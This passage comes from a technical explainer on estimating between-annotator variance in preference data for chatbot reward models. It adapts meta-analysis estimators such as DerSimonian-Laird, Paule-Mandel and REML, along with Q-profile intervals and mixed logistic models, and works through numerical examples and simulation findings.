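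Medical statisticians use a similar approach within a single trial. In *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity*, Hemming, Hughes and colleagues (2020) treat the hospitals in a multi-centre trial as separate studies and estimate how much the treatment's effect varies among them. They point out that this doesn't work when each hospital gives all its patients the same treatment, because differences between hospitals then can't be separated from differences in how well the treatment works. Groups of annotators likewise have to judge the same items. If French annotators judge one batch and Japanese annotators another, a difference in their votes may come from the batches. Recruiting the groups through different websites, or giving them translated instructions, creates a similar problem even if the items are identical.

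*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), a model for annotated data, uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. It can do this because it assumes that background explains the disagreements worth keeping. If someone has a firm view that is rare in their own group, one vote per item gives the model little basis for distinguishing them from a careless annotator.

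### Following people across many items

In GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled for emotion, some annotators regularly assign more labels per text than others, even after adjusting for which texts they saw. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that this pattern cannot be detected when a dataset leaves out annotator identifiers. It also warns that missing labels can look like disagreement. In another part of the analysis, one annotator gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of their apparent disagreement with the others came from the items they left blank.

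Generalizability theory explains why such habits don't reveal everything about how people differ on one item. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 to work out how much of the variation in test scores comes from the people taking a test, the examiners, the questions and other conditions. For annotators who rate responses, the model is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + I_i + J_j + (IJ)_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

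Here $I_i$ is how good annotators find item $i$ on average, $J_j$ is how generous annotator $j$ is in general, $(IJ)_{ij}$ is the interaction, or annotator $j$'s particular reaction to item $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is judgement noise. If each annotator rates each item only once, the interaction and the noise are confounded, meaning that only the variance of their sum can be estimated. The developer wants to know $\tau^2$, which for a single item is the variance of $J_j$ plus the variance of the interaction, so one of those two variances can't be separated from noise.

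Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, compares single and repeated scoring using simulated scores for 120 pieces of writing. Three human raters each score every piece once, so the interaction between rater and piece is combined with error in a single component of 0.391. Scoring more pieces wouldn't separate the two. Three language models each score every piece five times under each of four prompts, and the repeated runs separate run-to-run noise (0.108) from the interaction between model and piece (0.154). *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so its highest-order interaction is still mixed with error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same limitation.

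Research on taste shows how much this can hide. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, and to rate them all again a week later. Half of the women gave their own taste, and the other half guessed at other people's. These are the main components of the variance for the women who gave their own taste:

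| Source of variation | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| The item, as all the women saw it | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| A woman's general generosity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| A woman's reaction to a particular item | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

With only the first session, the last two rows would have merged into one component of about 69% for artworks and 44% for faces. Lasting differences between people on a single artwork make up about 60% of the variance (13.2% plus 46.5%). Without the second session, Leder and colleagues could only have placed that share between about 13% and 82%.

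Reward models can narrow this range by assuming that reactions follow a pattern. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability parameter, $\beta$, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A high $\beta$ means the annotator usually picks the response with the higher reward, and a $\beta$ near zero means they choose almost at random. But as long as $\beta$ is positive, everyone leans towards the same response. Two people who reliably prefer opposite responses don't fit this model, so fitting it attributes some of their real disagreement to unreliability.

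Other models give each person their own weights for features of a response, such as length. If someone chooses the shorter response on 45 items out of 50, the model can predict that they will prefer the short answer about gold and silver necklaces, and can treat that preference as real. But it can miss preferences that its features don't capture. An annotator who sells silver jewellery might have a firm view on that one item that doesn't show in their other votes, and the model would count it as noise. The model can also mistake noise for a real preference, because someone who usually prefers short answers might not choose the short necklace answer twice.

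### Repeating a small subset

Repeat votes cost money, and they estimate the average preference less precisely than the same number of votes from new people. In the example with 80% and 65% agreement, ten votes from ten people estimate the share for A with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With ten votes from five people who each vote twice, the standard error is about 16 points. Kishore's simulation shows the same effect with language models as raters. Running one model with one prompt five times raised the reliability of the scores from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. It therefore makes sense to collect mostly single votes and use a few repeats to estimate the noise.

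A developer can have a random sample of annotators repeat every item. Each item then has its own noise estimate, and the developer only has to assume that these annotators are as consistent as the others. Saravanan and colleagues simulate a version of this, adding 2 to 64 repeated pairs to the single votes on each item.

The other way is for all annotators to repeat a random sample of items. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), ten participants chose which actions a robot should take in 1,800 scenarios, and all of them saw the same 20 scenarios a second time. The researchers calculated how often each participant made the same decision both times about whether to select an action, and gave more consistent participants more weight in the overall results.

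We can't infer much about noise from this kind of score without comparing it with $b$. A participant who picks one of eight actions at random on each of two occasions will leave 78% of the decisions unchanged on average, because most actions go unselected both times. People who rarely select anything would look even more consistent.

A noise estimate from 20 scenarios is useful for the other 1,780 only if those are equally noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side again in 74% of cases where they had first called a response "much better", but in only 59% where they had called it "slightly better". A subset with too many clear cases can therefore make the other scenarios seem much less noisy than they are. Suppose self-agreement is 90% on the repeated items but only 60% on a contested item with inter-annotator agreement of 52%. Using 90% for the contested item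 gives a real share of 79% instead of the correct 17%.

Even a random subset of items gives only the average noise, and with yes-or-no votes the noise can't be the same on every item. Self-agreement of 80% implies an average noise variance of 0.10. But on an item where 95% of people choose A, the total variance of a vote is only 0.0475, so subtracting 0.10 gives a negative $\tau^2$. A laboratory can often assume that its instrument is about equally precise for similar samples, but the noise in yes-or-no votes has to shrink as people approach unanimity. A developer can group items into bands with similar vote shares and estimate the noise separately for each band. Each band then needs enough repeats, and dividing 20 items among four bands would leave about five in each.

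## How is the variance between annotators estimated?

When annotators judge an item more than once, subtracting judgement noise from the spread of their average answers gives the between-annotator variance. Meta-analysts usually do this with one of three estimators: DerSimonian-Laird, Paule-Mandel or restricted maximum likelihood (REML). The three estimates are the same when every annotator's average is equally precise, but they can differ widely when some annotators have answered more often than others.

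Suppose five annotators compare two responses on a scale from −100 (B far better) to 100 (A far better), and each rates the same item four times. Their averages are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55. Each annotator's ratings have a variance of 400, or a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging four ratings divides the variance by four, so the within-annotator variance $v$ of each average is 100.

The mean of the five averages is 30. The deviations from it are −20, −10, −5, 10 and 25, and their squares add up to 1,250. Dividing by four gives a sample variance of 312.5. All five people lean towards A, so they disagree only about how much better it is.

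### Q and its expected value

Written with weights, the heterogeneity statistic Q is

$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j (y_j - \bar{y}_w)^2, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{v_j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of annotators and $\bar{y}_w$ is their mean with weights $w_j$. In the example, Q is 1,250/100 = 12.5.

If the five annotators shared one true position, Q would average $n - 1$, or 4. The average would be 4 rather than 5 because we measure deviations from the annotators' own mean, which is always a little closer to their answers than the true mean is. If the errors were also normal, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and reach 12.5 only about 1.4% of the time. So the ratings are fairly good evidence that the annotators' true positions differ.

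Real differences make Q larger. With equal $v$, the squared deviations add up to $(n-1)(\tau^2 + v)$ on average, and dividing by $v$ gives

$$E[Q] = (n-1)\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2}{v}\right)$$

Setting this equal to the observed 12.5 gives $1 + \tau^2/100 = 3.125$. The estimated between-annotator variance $\tau^2$ is therefore 212.5, and $\tau$ is 14.6 points.

These calculations treat the noise variance as known. That causes little error in a trial with hundreds of patients, but annotators rarely rate an item more than a few times. If the noise variance of 400 is estimated from the 20 ratings in the example, the correct test uses an F distribution, and the p-value rises from 1.4% to 4.7%. Bakbergenuly and colleagues warn that $n-1$ approximates the expected value of Q well only for very large samples, and they propose versions of DerSimonian-Laird and Paule-Mandel that use a corrected value.

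### DerSimonian-Laird

Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published their estimator in 1986. It extends the calculation above to annotators with different sampling variances. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, a review of 16 estimators, give the expected value of Q as

$$E[Q] = (n-1) + \tau^2 C, \qquad C = \sum w_j - \frac{\sum w_j^2}{\sum w_j}$$

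Replacing the expected value with the observed one and solving for $\tau^2$ gives

$$\hat{\tau}^2_{DL} = \max\left(0, \frac{Q - (n-1)}{C}\right)$$

In the example every weight is 0.01, so $C$ is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 and the estimate is 8.5/0.04 = 212.5.

DerSimonian-Laird estimates $\tau^2$ using the weights $1/v_j$, which are the best ones for estimating the mean if annotators don't differ at all. In that case, an annotator who has rated the item 100 times should get 25 times the weight of someone who has rated it four times. But if $\tau^2$ is 212.5, the first person's average has a total variance of 216.5 and the second person's has 312.5. The first should then get only 1.4 times the weight, because more ratings from one person don't reduce the variance between people.

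It takes a single pass through the data, so many programs made it the default. It is still the most widely used estimator, according to *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*.

### Paule-Mandel

The Paule-Mandel estimator uses weights that include the differences between people:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{v_j + \tau^2}$$

When these weights use the true $\tau^2$, the weighted sum of squared deviations averages $n-1$ whether or not people differ. The estimate is the value of $\tau^2$ that makes the observed sum equal $n-1$. In the example, solving $1250/(100 + \tau^2) = 4$ again gives $\tau^2 = 212.5$.

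When the $v_j$ differ, the equation has no simple solution, because $\tau^2$ appears in every weight and also in the mean. Paule and Mandel (1989), in *Consensus Values, Regressions, and Weighting Factors*, solve it in steps:

1. Start with $\tau^2$ just above zero, then calculate the weights and the weighted mean.
2. Add up the weighted squared deviations and subtract $n-1$. If the result is negative at the start, stop and report zero.
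3. Otherwise divide the result by $\sum w_j^2 (y_j - \bar{y}_w)^2$ and add the quotient to $\tau^2$.
4. Repeat with the new $\tau^2$ until it stops changing.

Starting from zero, the example goes to 68, 146, 198, 212 and then 212.5.

Paule and Mandel built the method for laboratories with different numbers of measurements, so it applies directly to annotators with different numbers of ratings. They concede that they have no proof that their weights are optimal. The method doesn't need a normal distribution, though. Veroniki and colleagues cite a result that the weighted sum also averages $n-1$ for other distributions if the variances are known.

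### Restricted maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood finds the mean and $\tau^2$ that make the observed averages most probable, assuming normal distributions. When $v$ is the same for every annotator, its estimate of $\tau^2$ is the average squared deviation from the fitted mean, minus $v$. In the example, this is 1250/5 − 100 = 150. Maximum likelihood estimates of $\tau^2$ are too low on average because the method treats the fitted mean as the true mean.

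REML fixes this by removing the mean from the likelihood, so that only the differences among annotators count. Langan, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of heterogeneity variance estimators in simulated random-effects meta-analyses*, give the solution as

$$\hat{\tau}^2_{REML} = \max\left(0, \frac{\sum w_j^2\left((y_j - \bar{y}_w)^2 - v_j\right)}{\sum w_j^2} + \frac{1}{\sum w_j}\right)$$

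where $w_j$ is again $1/(v_j + \tau^2)$. Since $\tau^2$ is on both sides, a computer has to repeat the calculation until it settles. In the example the first term is 150, as before, and the second adds 312.5/5 = 62.5, for a total of 212.5.

The weights are squared so that each person's estimate of $\tau^2$ is weighted by its precision. Each person's squared deviation, minus their $v_j$, is a rough estimate of $\tau^2$. For normal data, the variance of that estimate is proportional to $(v_j + \tau^2)^2$, so its precision is proportional to $w_j^2$.

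All three estimators replace a negative result with zero, and switching between them often doesn't avoid a zero estimate. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) reanalyses three studies of a gene variant in juvenile arthritis, and each estimator gives zero.

### When people give different numbers of ratings

Now suppose the five averages stay the same and a single rating still has a variance of 400, but two annotators give two ratings, two give four and one gives eight. Their averages have variances of 200, 100 and 50. The estimate of $\tau^2$ then depends on which person gave the eight ratings:

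| Ratings from the annotators at 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55 | DerSimonian-Laird | Paule-Mandel | REML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 212.5 | 212.5 | 212.5 |
| 2, 4, 8, 4, 2 | 95 | 138 | 82 |
| 4, 2, 2, 4, 8 | 325 | 230 | 267 |

Every estimate falls when the annotator at 25 gives eight ratings, because the best-measured person is then near the middle, and rises when the annotator at 55 gives them instead. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate changes a lot because the method always gives someone with eight ratings four times the weight of someone with two. The Paule-Mandel estimate changes least because adding $\tau^2$ to every variance evens out the weights. Its weight ratio in the middle row is only 1.8. REML squares its weights, so its ratio in that row is about 4.6, which helps explain why its estimate falls even below DerSimonian-Laird's. In the bottom row $\tau^2$ is larger, so REML's ratio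 is only 2.2.

Experts disagree about which of these estimators to use. Veroniki and colleagues recommend Paule-Mandel in general, and REML as well for continuous data such as ratings. Langan and colleagues later simulated meta-analyses that mix small and large studies, which they say the simulations favouring Paule-Mandel had not done. They found that Paule-Mandel overestimated the variance in these cases, probably because small studies get so much weight, and they recommend REML. The number of repeats per annotator can easily be this uneven in crowdsourced data, so REML seems the better default for ratings. A developer who collects the same number of repeats from every annotator doesn't have to choose between them.

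### Whose noise goes into v?

A trial's variance can be calculated from its own patients, but four ratings are too few to calculate an annotator's $v_j$ the same way. Suppose the annotator whose mean is 55 happened to give 54, 55, 55 and 56, while everyone else's ratings varied as before. The usual formula then gives this person a $v_j$ of 0.17 instead of 100. Under DerSimonian-Laird, they get 600 times the weight of anyone else, and the estimate of $\tau^2$ rises from 212.5 to 496. Paule-Mandel is less sensitive and gives 267.

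If we average the noise variance over all five people, the common $v$ is 80 and all three estimators give 232.5. Paule and Mandel did something similar in their worked example on oxygen in silicon wafers, where 16 of the 20 groups had only two measurements.

When every annotator gives the same number of repeats, pooling works even if some are noisier than others, because estimating $\tau^2$ requires only the correct average noise. The expected sample variance of the annotators' averages is $\tau^2$ plus the mean of the $v_j$, however unequal the $v_j$ are. Subtracting that mean gives an estimator that Veroniki and colleagues trace to the statistician William Cochran and name after Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin. Before truncation, it is unbiased if the noise estimates are. It doesn't weight annotators by how many ratings they gave, so it gives 182.5 in both of the uneven rows above. Langan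 and colleagues found that it too tended to overestimate $\tau^2$ when studies differed greatly in size.

A developer can also skip the averages and fit a model to the 20 raw ratings, treating each rating as the sum of a common mean, a personal deviation and noise. REML then estimates both variances at once. In the original example, it gives 400 for the noise and 212.5 for the differences between people. A company that collects its own ratings has the raw data it needs to do this. Meta-analysts work in two steps largely because trials publish summaries without the individual patients' data.

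### Votes on the probability scale and the log-odds scale

Votes are harder to analyze than ratings because their noise depends on the position the analyst is trying to estimate. An annotator with true position $\theta_j$ who votes $m_j$ times has a vote share with variance $\theta_j(1-\theta_j)/m_j$. This variance is largest for an annotator split evenly between the two options and zero for one who always chooses A.

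The analyst also has to choose a scale. On the probability scale, $\tau^2$ is half the gap between test-retest and inter-annotator agreement, so it relates directly to how often people disagree. The log-odds scale, $\ln(\theta/(1-\theta))$, is the scale of reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry model. Lin and Xu (2020) point out in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* that log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes a normal distribution of true positions more plausible. But $\tau$ is harder to interpret on this scale. If the average log-odds are 0.41 and $\tau$ is 1, people one standard deviation below and above the average choose A about 36% and 80% of the time.

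The scale also changes who gets the most weight. Suppose each person votes four times and the analyst uses the standard formulas:

| Votes for A | Share | Variance of the share | Log-odds | Variance of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.047 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.20 (corrected) | 2.22 (corrected) |

On the probability scale, the annotator who always chose A has an estimated variance of zero, so the weight $1/v_j$ is infinite and DerSimonian-Laird fails. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* warns of a milder problem, where studies with shares close to 0 or 1 get far too much weight. Pooling again solves the problem. Dividing each person's $p_j(1-p_j)$ by $m_j - 1$ instead of $m_j$ gives an unbiased noise estimate, and the analyst can subtract the average of these estimates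 from the sample variance of the shares. For five annotators with two votes each, this is the same calculation that gave a $\tau^2$ of 0.20 when one of them switched.

An annotator who always chooses A has infinite log-odds. The half-vote correction makes the score finite by adding half a vote to each option, so four votes out of four for A give ln(4.5/0.5), or 2.20. After 20 votes out of 20, the same annotator would score 3.71, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The variance would barely fall, from 2.22 to 2.05. The result therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary half vote.

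Unanimous annotators also get the least weight on this scale, because the estimate and its variance both come from the same count. Lin and Xu describe this dependence as a well-known source of substantial bias when samples are small. An arcsine transformation avoids it because the variance then depends only on the number of votes, but the transformed values are hard to interpret and are bounded, which doesn't suit a normal distribution.

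The error can be large enough to hide real differences between annotators. Suppose half of a large population choose A 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Each person votes four times, and the analyst adds half a vote to each side for anyone who votes the same way all four times. Q averages about 0.92 per annotator, less than the 1 per annotator expected if nobody differed. DerSimonian-Laird, Paule-Mandel and REML would all give a $\tau^2$ of zero, even with a million annotators. The estimated average vote share for A would be about 66%, while the true average is 70%.

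Adding people doesn't fix this error, because it comes from the small number of votes per person. Hanada and Sugimoto (2025), in *Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models*, prove the corresponding result for the mean. If each study's estimate has a bias that depends on the study's size, adding studies doesn't remove the bias but narrows the uncertainty around the wrong value. With enough studies, a test will reject the true mean.

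### Fitting a model to the raw votes

A mixed logistic model avoids these problems because it never calculates a score or a variance for each person. It describes how the counts arise. If annotator $j$ chooses A $k_j$ times out of $m_j$, then

$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(m_j, \theta_j), \qquad \ln\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j} = \mu + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Nobody knows $u_j$, so the model averages over all its possible values. The probability of one person's votes is

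$$L_j(\mu, \tau^2) = \int \binom{m_j}{k_j} \theta_j^{k_j} (1-\theta_j)^{m_j-k_j} \, \phi(u_j; \tau^2) \, du_j$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The computer evaluates the integral numerically, multiplies the results for all annotators and looks for the $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ that make the product largest.

The mixed model needs no correction when an annotator votes for A four times out of four. That result is fairly likely for someone with a true position of 0.8 and very likely for someone at 0.99, and the integral covers both possibilities. In the population where half choose A 90% of the time and half choose it 50% of the time, 36% of people will vote for A all four times and 3% will vote for B all four times. If everyone chose A at the average rate of 70%, those figures would be 24% and 1%. The mixed model can use this excess of unanimous annotators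 as evidence of real differences, whereas the two-step method gives unanimous annotators the least weight.

Hanada and Sugimoto show that the model needs only each unit's count and number of observations, and that its estimates approach the true values as units are added, even if each unit has few observations. This suits annotation, where it is usually easier to find more people than to get more repeats from each one. Lin and Xu also prefer mixed models to the two-step methods.

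A mixed model can't estimate $\tau^2$ without repeated votes from the same person. With one vote per person, a mean log-odds $\mu$ of 0.41 with no differences between people fits a 60% share just as well as a $\mu$ of about 0.63 with a between-person standard deviation $\tau$ of 2. Any $\tau^2$ that software reports for such data comes from its starting values or its stopping rule.

If three annotators choose A every time and two choose B every time, the fit keeps improving as $\tau^2$ grows, so $\tau^2$ has no finite estimate. A developer who expects such firm camps is better off using the probability scale, for example with a beta-binomial model that treats the annotator as the unit instead of the item, because a beta distribution can put most annotators' probabilities close to 0 or 1.

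Small panels also cause problems. Lin and Xu warn that the fitting procedure may fail to converge with fewer than about ten studies or events, and Hanada and Sugimoto note that estimates of $\tau^2$ tend to be too low when there are few studies. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2018), in *Meta-analysis of binary outcomes via generalized linear mixed models*, observed that belief in these models rested on theory, with too few simulations to support it. So for a single item with five annotators, the mixed model describes the data correctly but may not produce a usable estimate.

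### Has anyone used these estimators on annotators?

No published study seems to have applied DerSimonian-Laird, Paule-Mandel or REML in this way to people who judge chatbot responses, or to text annotators more generally. The closest case comes from radiology. *Improving Image Quality of Chest Radiography* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treated four radiologists as the studies in a random-effects meta-analysis. Each radiologist compared ordinary chest X-rays of 52 healthy volunteers with enhanced versions and scored their preference from 1 (strongly for the ordinary image) to 5 (strongly for the enhanced one). The pooled scores significantly favoured one type of enhanced image for 9 of 13 parts of the chest.

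Yoon and colleagues describe the model much as a developer would, with random error in each reader's ratings and true differences between readers. However, they don't mention any repeat readings of the same pair, so a reader's variance apparently comes from the spread of their scores over the 52 volunteers. That spread includes real differences between the images. With variance estimated this way, a radiologist who gave every pair the same score would count as consistent and get the most weight.

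The analysis can still show whether readers differ in their average preference over many images, though it will slightly understate the differences. All four readers saw the same volunteers, so an unusually clear image raises everyone's average together, and the model wrongly counts this shared change as error in each reader's score. The analysis can't show how much radiologists differ on one pair of images. Yoon and colleagues wanted only the overall preference, and they report pooled means with confidence intervals.

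Annotation researchers more often estimate variance components directly from the ratings. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a model with a random effect for each dialogue and each annotator, and has about five annotators per dialogue. The model's residual combines a person's reaction to a particular dialogue with judgement noise, so the model can't estimate $\tau^2$ for a single item.

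## How far off is the estimate with three to ten annotators?

With three to ten annotators, the estimated between-annotator variance $\tau^2$ for a single item is often less than half or more than twice the true value, even if the developer knows exactly how noisy the annotators are. Medical statisticians often work with numbers this small. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* cites a median of three studies per meta-analysis in health research, close to the three to five annotators per pair in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

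Bias and imprecision both contribute to the error. An estimator is biased if its estimates are too high or too low on average over many panels of annotators, and imprecise if they vary a lot from one panel to the next. With three to ten annotators, imprecision usually adds more error than bias, and switching estimators does little to reduce it.

### Truncation when the noise is known

In the simplest case, scores are normal and everyone has the same known within-annotator variance $v$. DerSimonian-Laird, Paule-Mandel and REML then all subtract $v$ from the sample variance $s^2$ of the annotators' averages and replace a negative result with zero. With $n$ annotators, $s^2$ varies from panel to panel as a multiple of a chi-squared variable:

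$$s^2 \sim (\tau^2 + v)\,\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

A chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom averages $n-1$, so $s^2$ averages $\tau^2 + v$, and subtracting $v$ gives $\tau^2$ on average. That average includes negative estimates, which offset the overestimates from panels whose scores happen to lie too far apart. Replacing the negative estimates with zero therefore makes the average too high.

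Suppose the annotators don't differ at all. The estimate is then zero whenever the chi-squared variable falls below $n-1$. With three annotators, this happens with probability $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. The other 37% of panels seem to show real differences, and the estimate averages $e^{-1}v$, or $0.37v$, over all panels. With five annotators, the estimate is zero 59% of the time and averages $0.27v$.

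Now suppose $\tau^2$ equals $v$, so that real differences make up half the variance in the annotators' averages. The estimate is still zero whenever the chi-squared variable falls below $(n-1)/2$, which happens 39% of the time with three annotators and 26% with five.

| | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No real differences** | | | |
| Estimate is zero | 63% | 59% | 56% |
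| Average estimate (true value 0) | $0.37v$ | $0.27v$ | $0.18v$ |
| **Half the variance is real** | | | |
| Estimate is zero | 39% | 26% | 12% |
| Average estimate (true value $v$) | $1.21v$ | $1.10v$ | $1.03v$ |
| Estimate is less than half the true value | 53% | 44% | 34% |
| Estimate is more than twice the true value | 22% | 20% | 14% |

With five annotators and half the variance real, the bias is only 10%, but the estimate is off by more than a factor of two in 64% of panels. An estimate of zero is also weak evidence that people agree, because with five annotators it is only a little over twice as likely when nobody differs as when half the variance is real. With ten annotators, it is about four and a half times as likely.

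Truncation bias matters more when a developer averages the estimates from many items, because averaging cancels random error but not bias. If annotators' real preferences didn't differ on any of 10,000 items, five annotators per item would still give an average estimated $\tau^2$ of $0.27v$, and about a fifth of the variance would seem to come from real differences. Keeping the negative estimates in the average avoids this.

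### Why more repeats don't solve the problem

Before truncation, the standard deviation of the estimate is

$$(\tau^2 + v)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

When $\tau^2$ equals $v$ and there are five annotators, the standard error of the estimate is $1.41v$, which is larger than the variance the developer is trying to measure. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of $\tau^2$ would take 129 annotators.

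Asking the same five people to rate the item more often reduces $v$ but doesn't change $\tau^2$, which is also in the formula. Even with unlimited repeats, the estimate's standard deviation would be 71% of $\tau^2$. The developer would know each person's average rating exactly, but five people are a small sample of everyone who might have judged the item.

### The Q-profile interval

An interval for $\tau^2$ shows the imprecision directly. The usual choice is the Q-profile interval, which uses the same weighted sum as the Paule-Mandel estimator:

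$$Q(\tau^2) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{(y_j - \bar{y}_w)^2}{v_j + \tau^2}$$

At the true $\tau^2$, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The 95% interval contains every $\tau^2$ for which the sum lies between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution. The sum shrinks as $\tau^2$ grows, so the 97.5th percentile gives the interval's lower limit and the 2.5th gives its upper limit.

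In the example with five annotators whose averages are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55, the estimate of $\tau^2$ was 212.5. The squared deviations add up to 1,250, $v$ is 100, and the two percentiles with 4 degrees of freedom are 0.484 and 11.14. Solving $1250/(100 + \tau^2) = 11.14$ gives a lower limit of about 12, and replacing 11.14 with 0.484 gives an upper limit of about 2,480.

On the scale from −100 to 100, $\tau$ is somewhere between 3.5 and 50 points. If the mean position is 30, practically everyone prefers A when $\tau$ is 3.5, but about 27% of people prefer B when $\tau$ is 50, even though all five annotators leaned towards A. A developer would probably want one chatbot in the first case and might want personalisation in the second.

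The next table shows how the interval would change if panels of other sizes had the same sample variance, 312.5, and the same $v$.

| Annotators | 95% interval for $\tau^2$ | 95% interval for $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to about 12,200 | 0 to 111 |
| 5 | 12 to 2,480 | 3.5 to 50 |
| 10 | 48 to 940 | 7 to 31 |
| 50 | 118 to 385 | 11 to 20 |

No set of positions on this scale can have a standard deviation above 100, so the interval for three annotators doesn't rule out anything.

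Veroniki and colleagues point out that the Q-profile interval is exact if the random-effects model holds, so it contains the true $\tau^2$ in 95% of panels, however few annotators there are. Analysts set a negative lower limit to zero. Sometimes the annotators agree more closely than their noise should allow, so no value of $\tau^2$ fits and the interval is empty. This happens 2.5% of the time when their true preferences don't differ. The Paule-Mandel estimate always lies inside the interval, whereas other estimates can fall outside it.

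Intervals from more realistic data are just as wide. van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q-statistic*, simulated trials with 30 to 300 patients per group and a true $\tau$ of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. When half the control patients had the outcome, the interval for $\tau$ was on average 1.45 wide with five trials, 0.79 with ten and 0.16 with 160.

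The five-annotator interval excludes zero, but only because the calculation treats $v$ as known. An interval based on the F distribution would include zero.

### Which estimators are too high or too low?

Langan and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of variance estimators. They had earlier reviewed 12 simulation studies and found little agreement, perhaps because eight of the studies recommended new methods developed by their own authors. In the new comparison, they proposed no method of their own and tested nine estimators on simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 100 studies. They simulated 5,000 meta-analyses for each combination of settings, with continuous outcomes in 320 combinations and binary outcomes in 5,120. Depending on the combination, real differences accounted for an average of 0% to 95% of the variance.

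In many settings with fewer than about 10 to 20 studies, the standard estimators were too high on average, as truncation would lead us to expect. But other errors sometimes outweighed truncation:

| Estimator | Too high on average | Too low on average |
|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird | Few studies, in most settings | Small studies with large real differences, especially with binary outcomes |
| REML | Much like DerSimonian-Laird | In some of the same settings, but often by much less |
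| Paule-Mandel | Few studies, or studies of very different sizes | Often less than DerSimonian-Laird |
| Cochran (Hedges-Olkin) | Small to moderate real differences | Rarely, apart from rare outcomes |
| Sidik-Jonkman | Small to moderate real differences, sometimes by more than 100% | Rarely, apart from rare outcomes |
| Hartung-Makambi | Small studies with little or no real difference | Moderate to large real differences |

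The Sidik-Jonkman and Hartung-Makambi methods always give a positive estimate, even when there are no real differences between annotators. A developer who switched to one of them to avoid false zeros would therefore be assuming that annotators differ.

The other three estimators in the comparison are variants of these. One starts with DerSimonian-Laird and then updates the weights once, as in the Paule-Mandel method. This two-step estimator performed almost the same as REML in every setting.

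Langan and colleagues suggest that DerSimonian-Laird underestimates $\tau^2$ when studies are small because its weights depend only on the estimated sampling variances, which are imprecise and often biased in such studies. These errors affect REML and Paule-Mandel less because their weights also include $\tau^2$. Small binary samples lower the estimates further because the most extreme results get the least weight, as happens with unanimous annotators on the log-odds scale.

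When the outcome occurred in only 5% or 1% of patients, every estimator gave results that were far too low unless the studies were very large. The equivalent in preference data is a panel in which each annotator almost always votes the same way.

DerSimonian-Laird had a fairly low mean squared error in some settings where it underestimated heterogeneity. Langan and colleagues don't treat this as an advantage, because an underestimate can't go below zero while an overestimate has no upper limit. An estimator that is usually too low can therefore have a low mean squared error while missing most of the real differences.

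They prefer REML partly for practical reasons. They call their recommendations a subjective trade-off between many performance measures, and REML and the two-step estimator came out about equal. They chose REML because it is well known, most statistical software includes it, and researchers already use it when they fit one model to raw data from all the patients. This last reason applies directly to annotators.

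Even so, Langan and colleagues advise against relying on REML or any other single estimate to judge the size of real differences in most meta-analyses, and they recommend always reporting an interval for $\tau^2$ as well. With fewer than ten studies, all nine estimators were imprecise and often missed large differences, and only 14% of the meta-analyses in the Cochrane database have ten or more studies.

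In a simulation from *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (2026), a heterogeneity measure calculated from $\tau^2$ also had less bias and variance with ten studies than with three. The DerSimonian-Laird version varied less than the REML and Paule-Mandel versions but was generally more biased, particularly when the real differences were large.

The estimate is probably further off for reward data than in these simulations, because the smallest studies that Langan and colleagues simulated had 40 participants, whereas an annotator might rate an item two to four times.

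### When the noise has to be estimated too

With so few ratings per person, estimating $v$ tends to make the estimate of $\tau^2$ too high when the scores are plain averages, and too low when they are log-odds or other scores whose estimated variance depends on the score itself.

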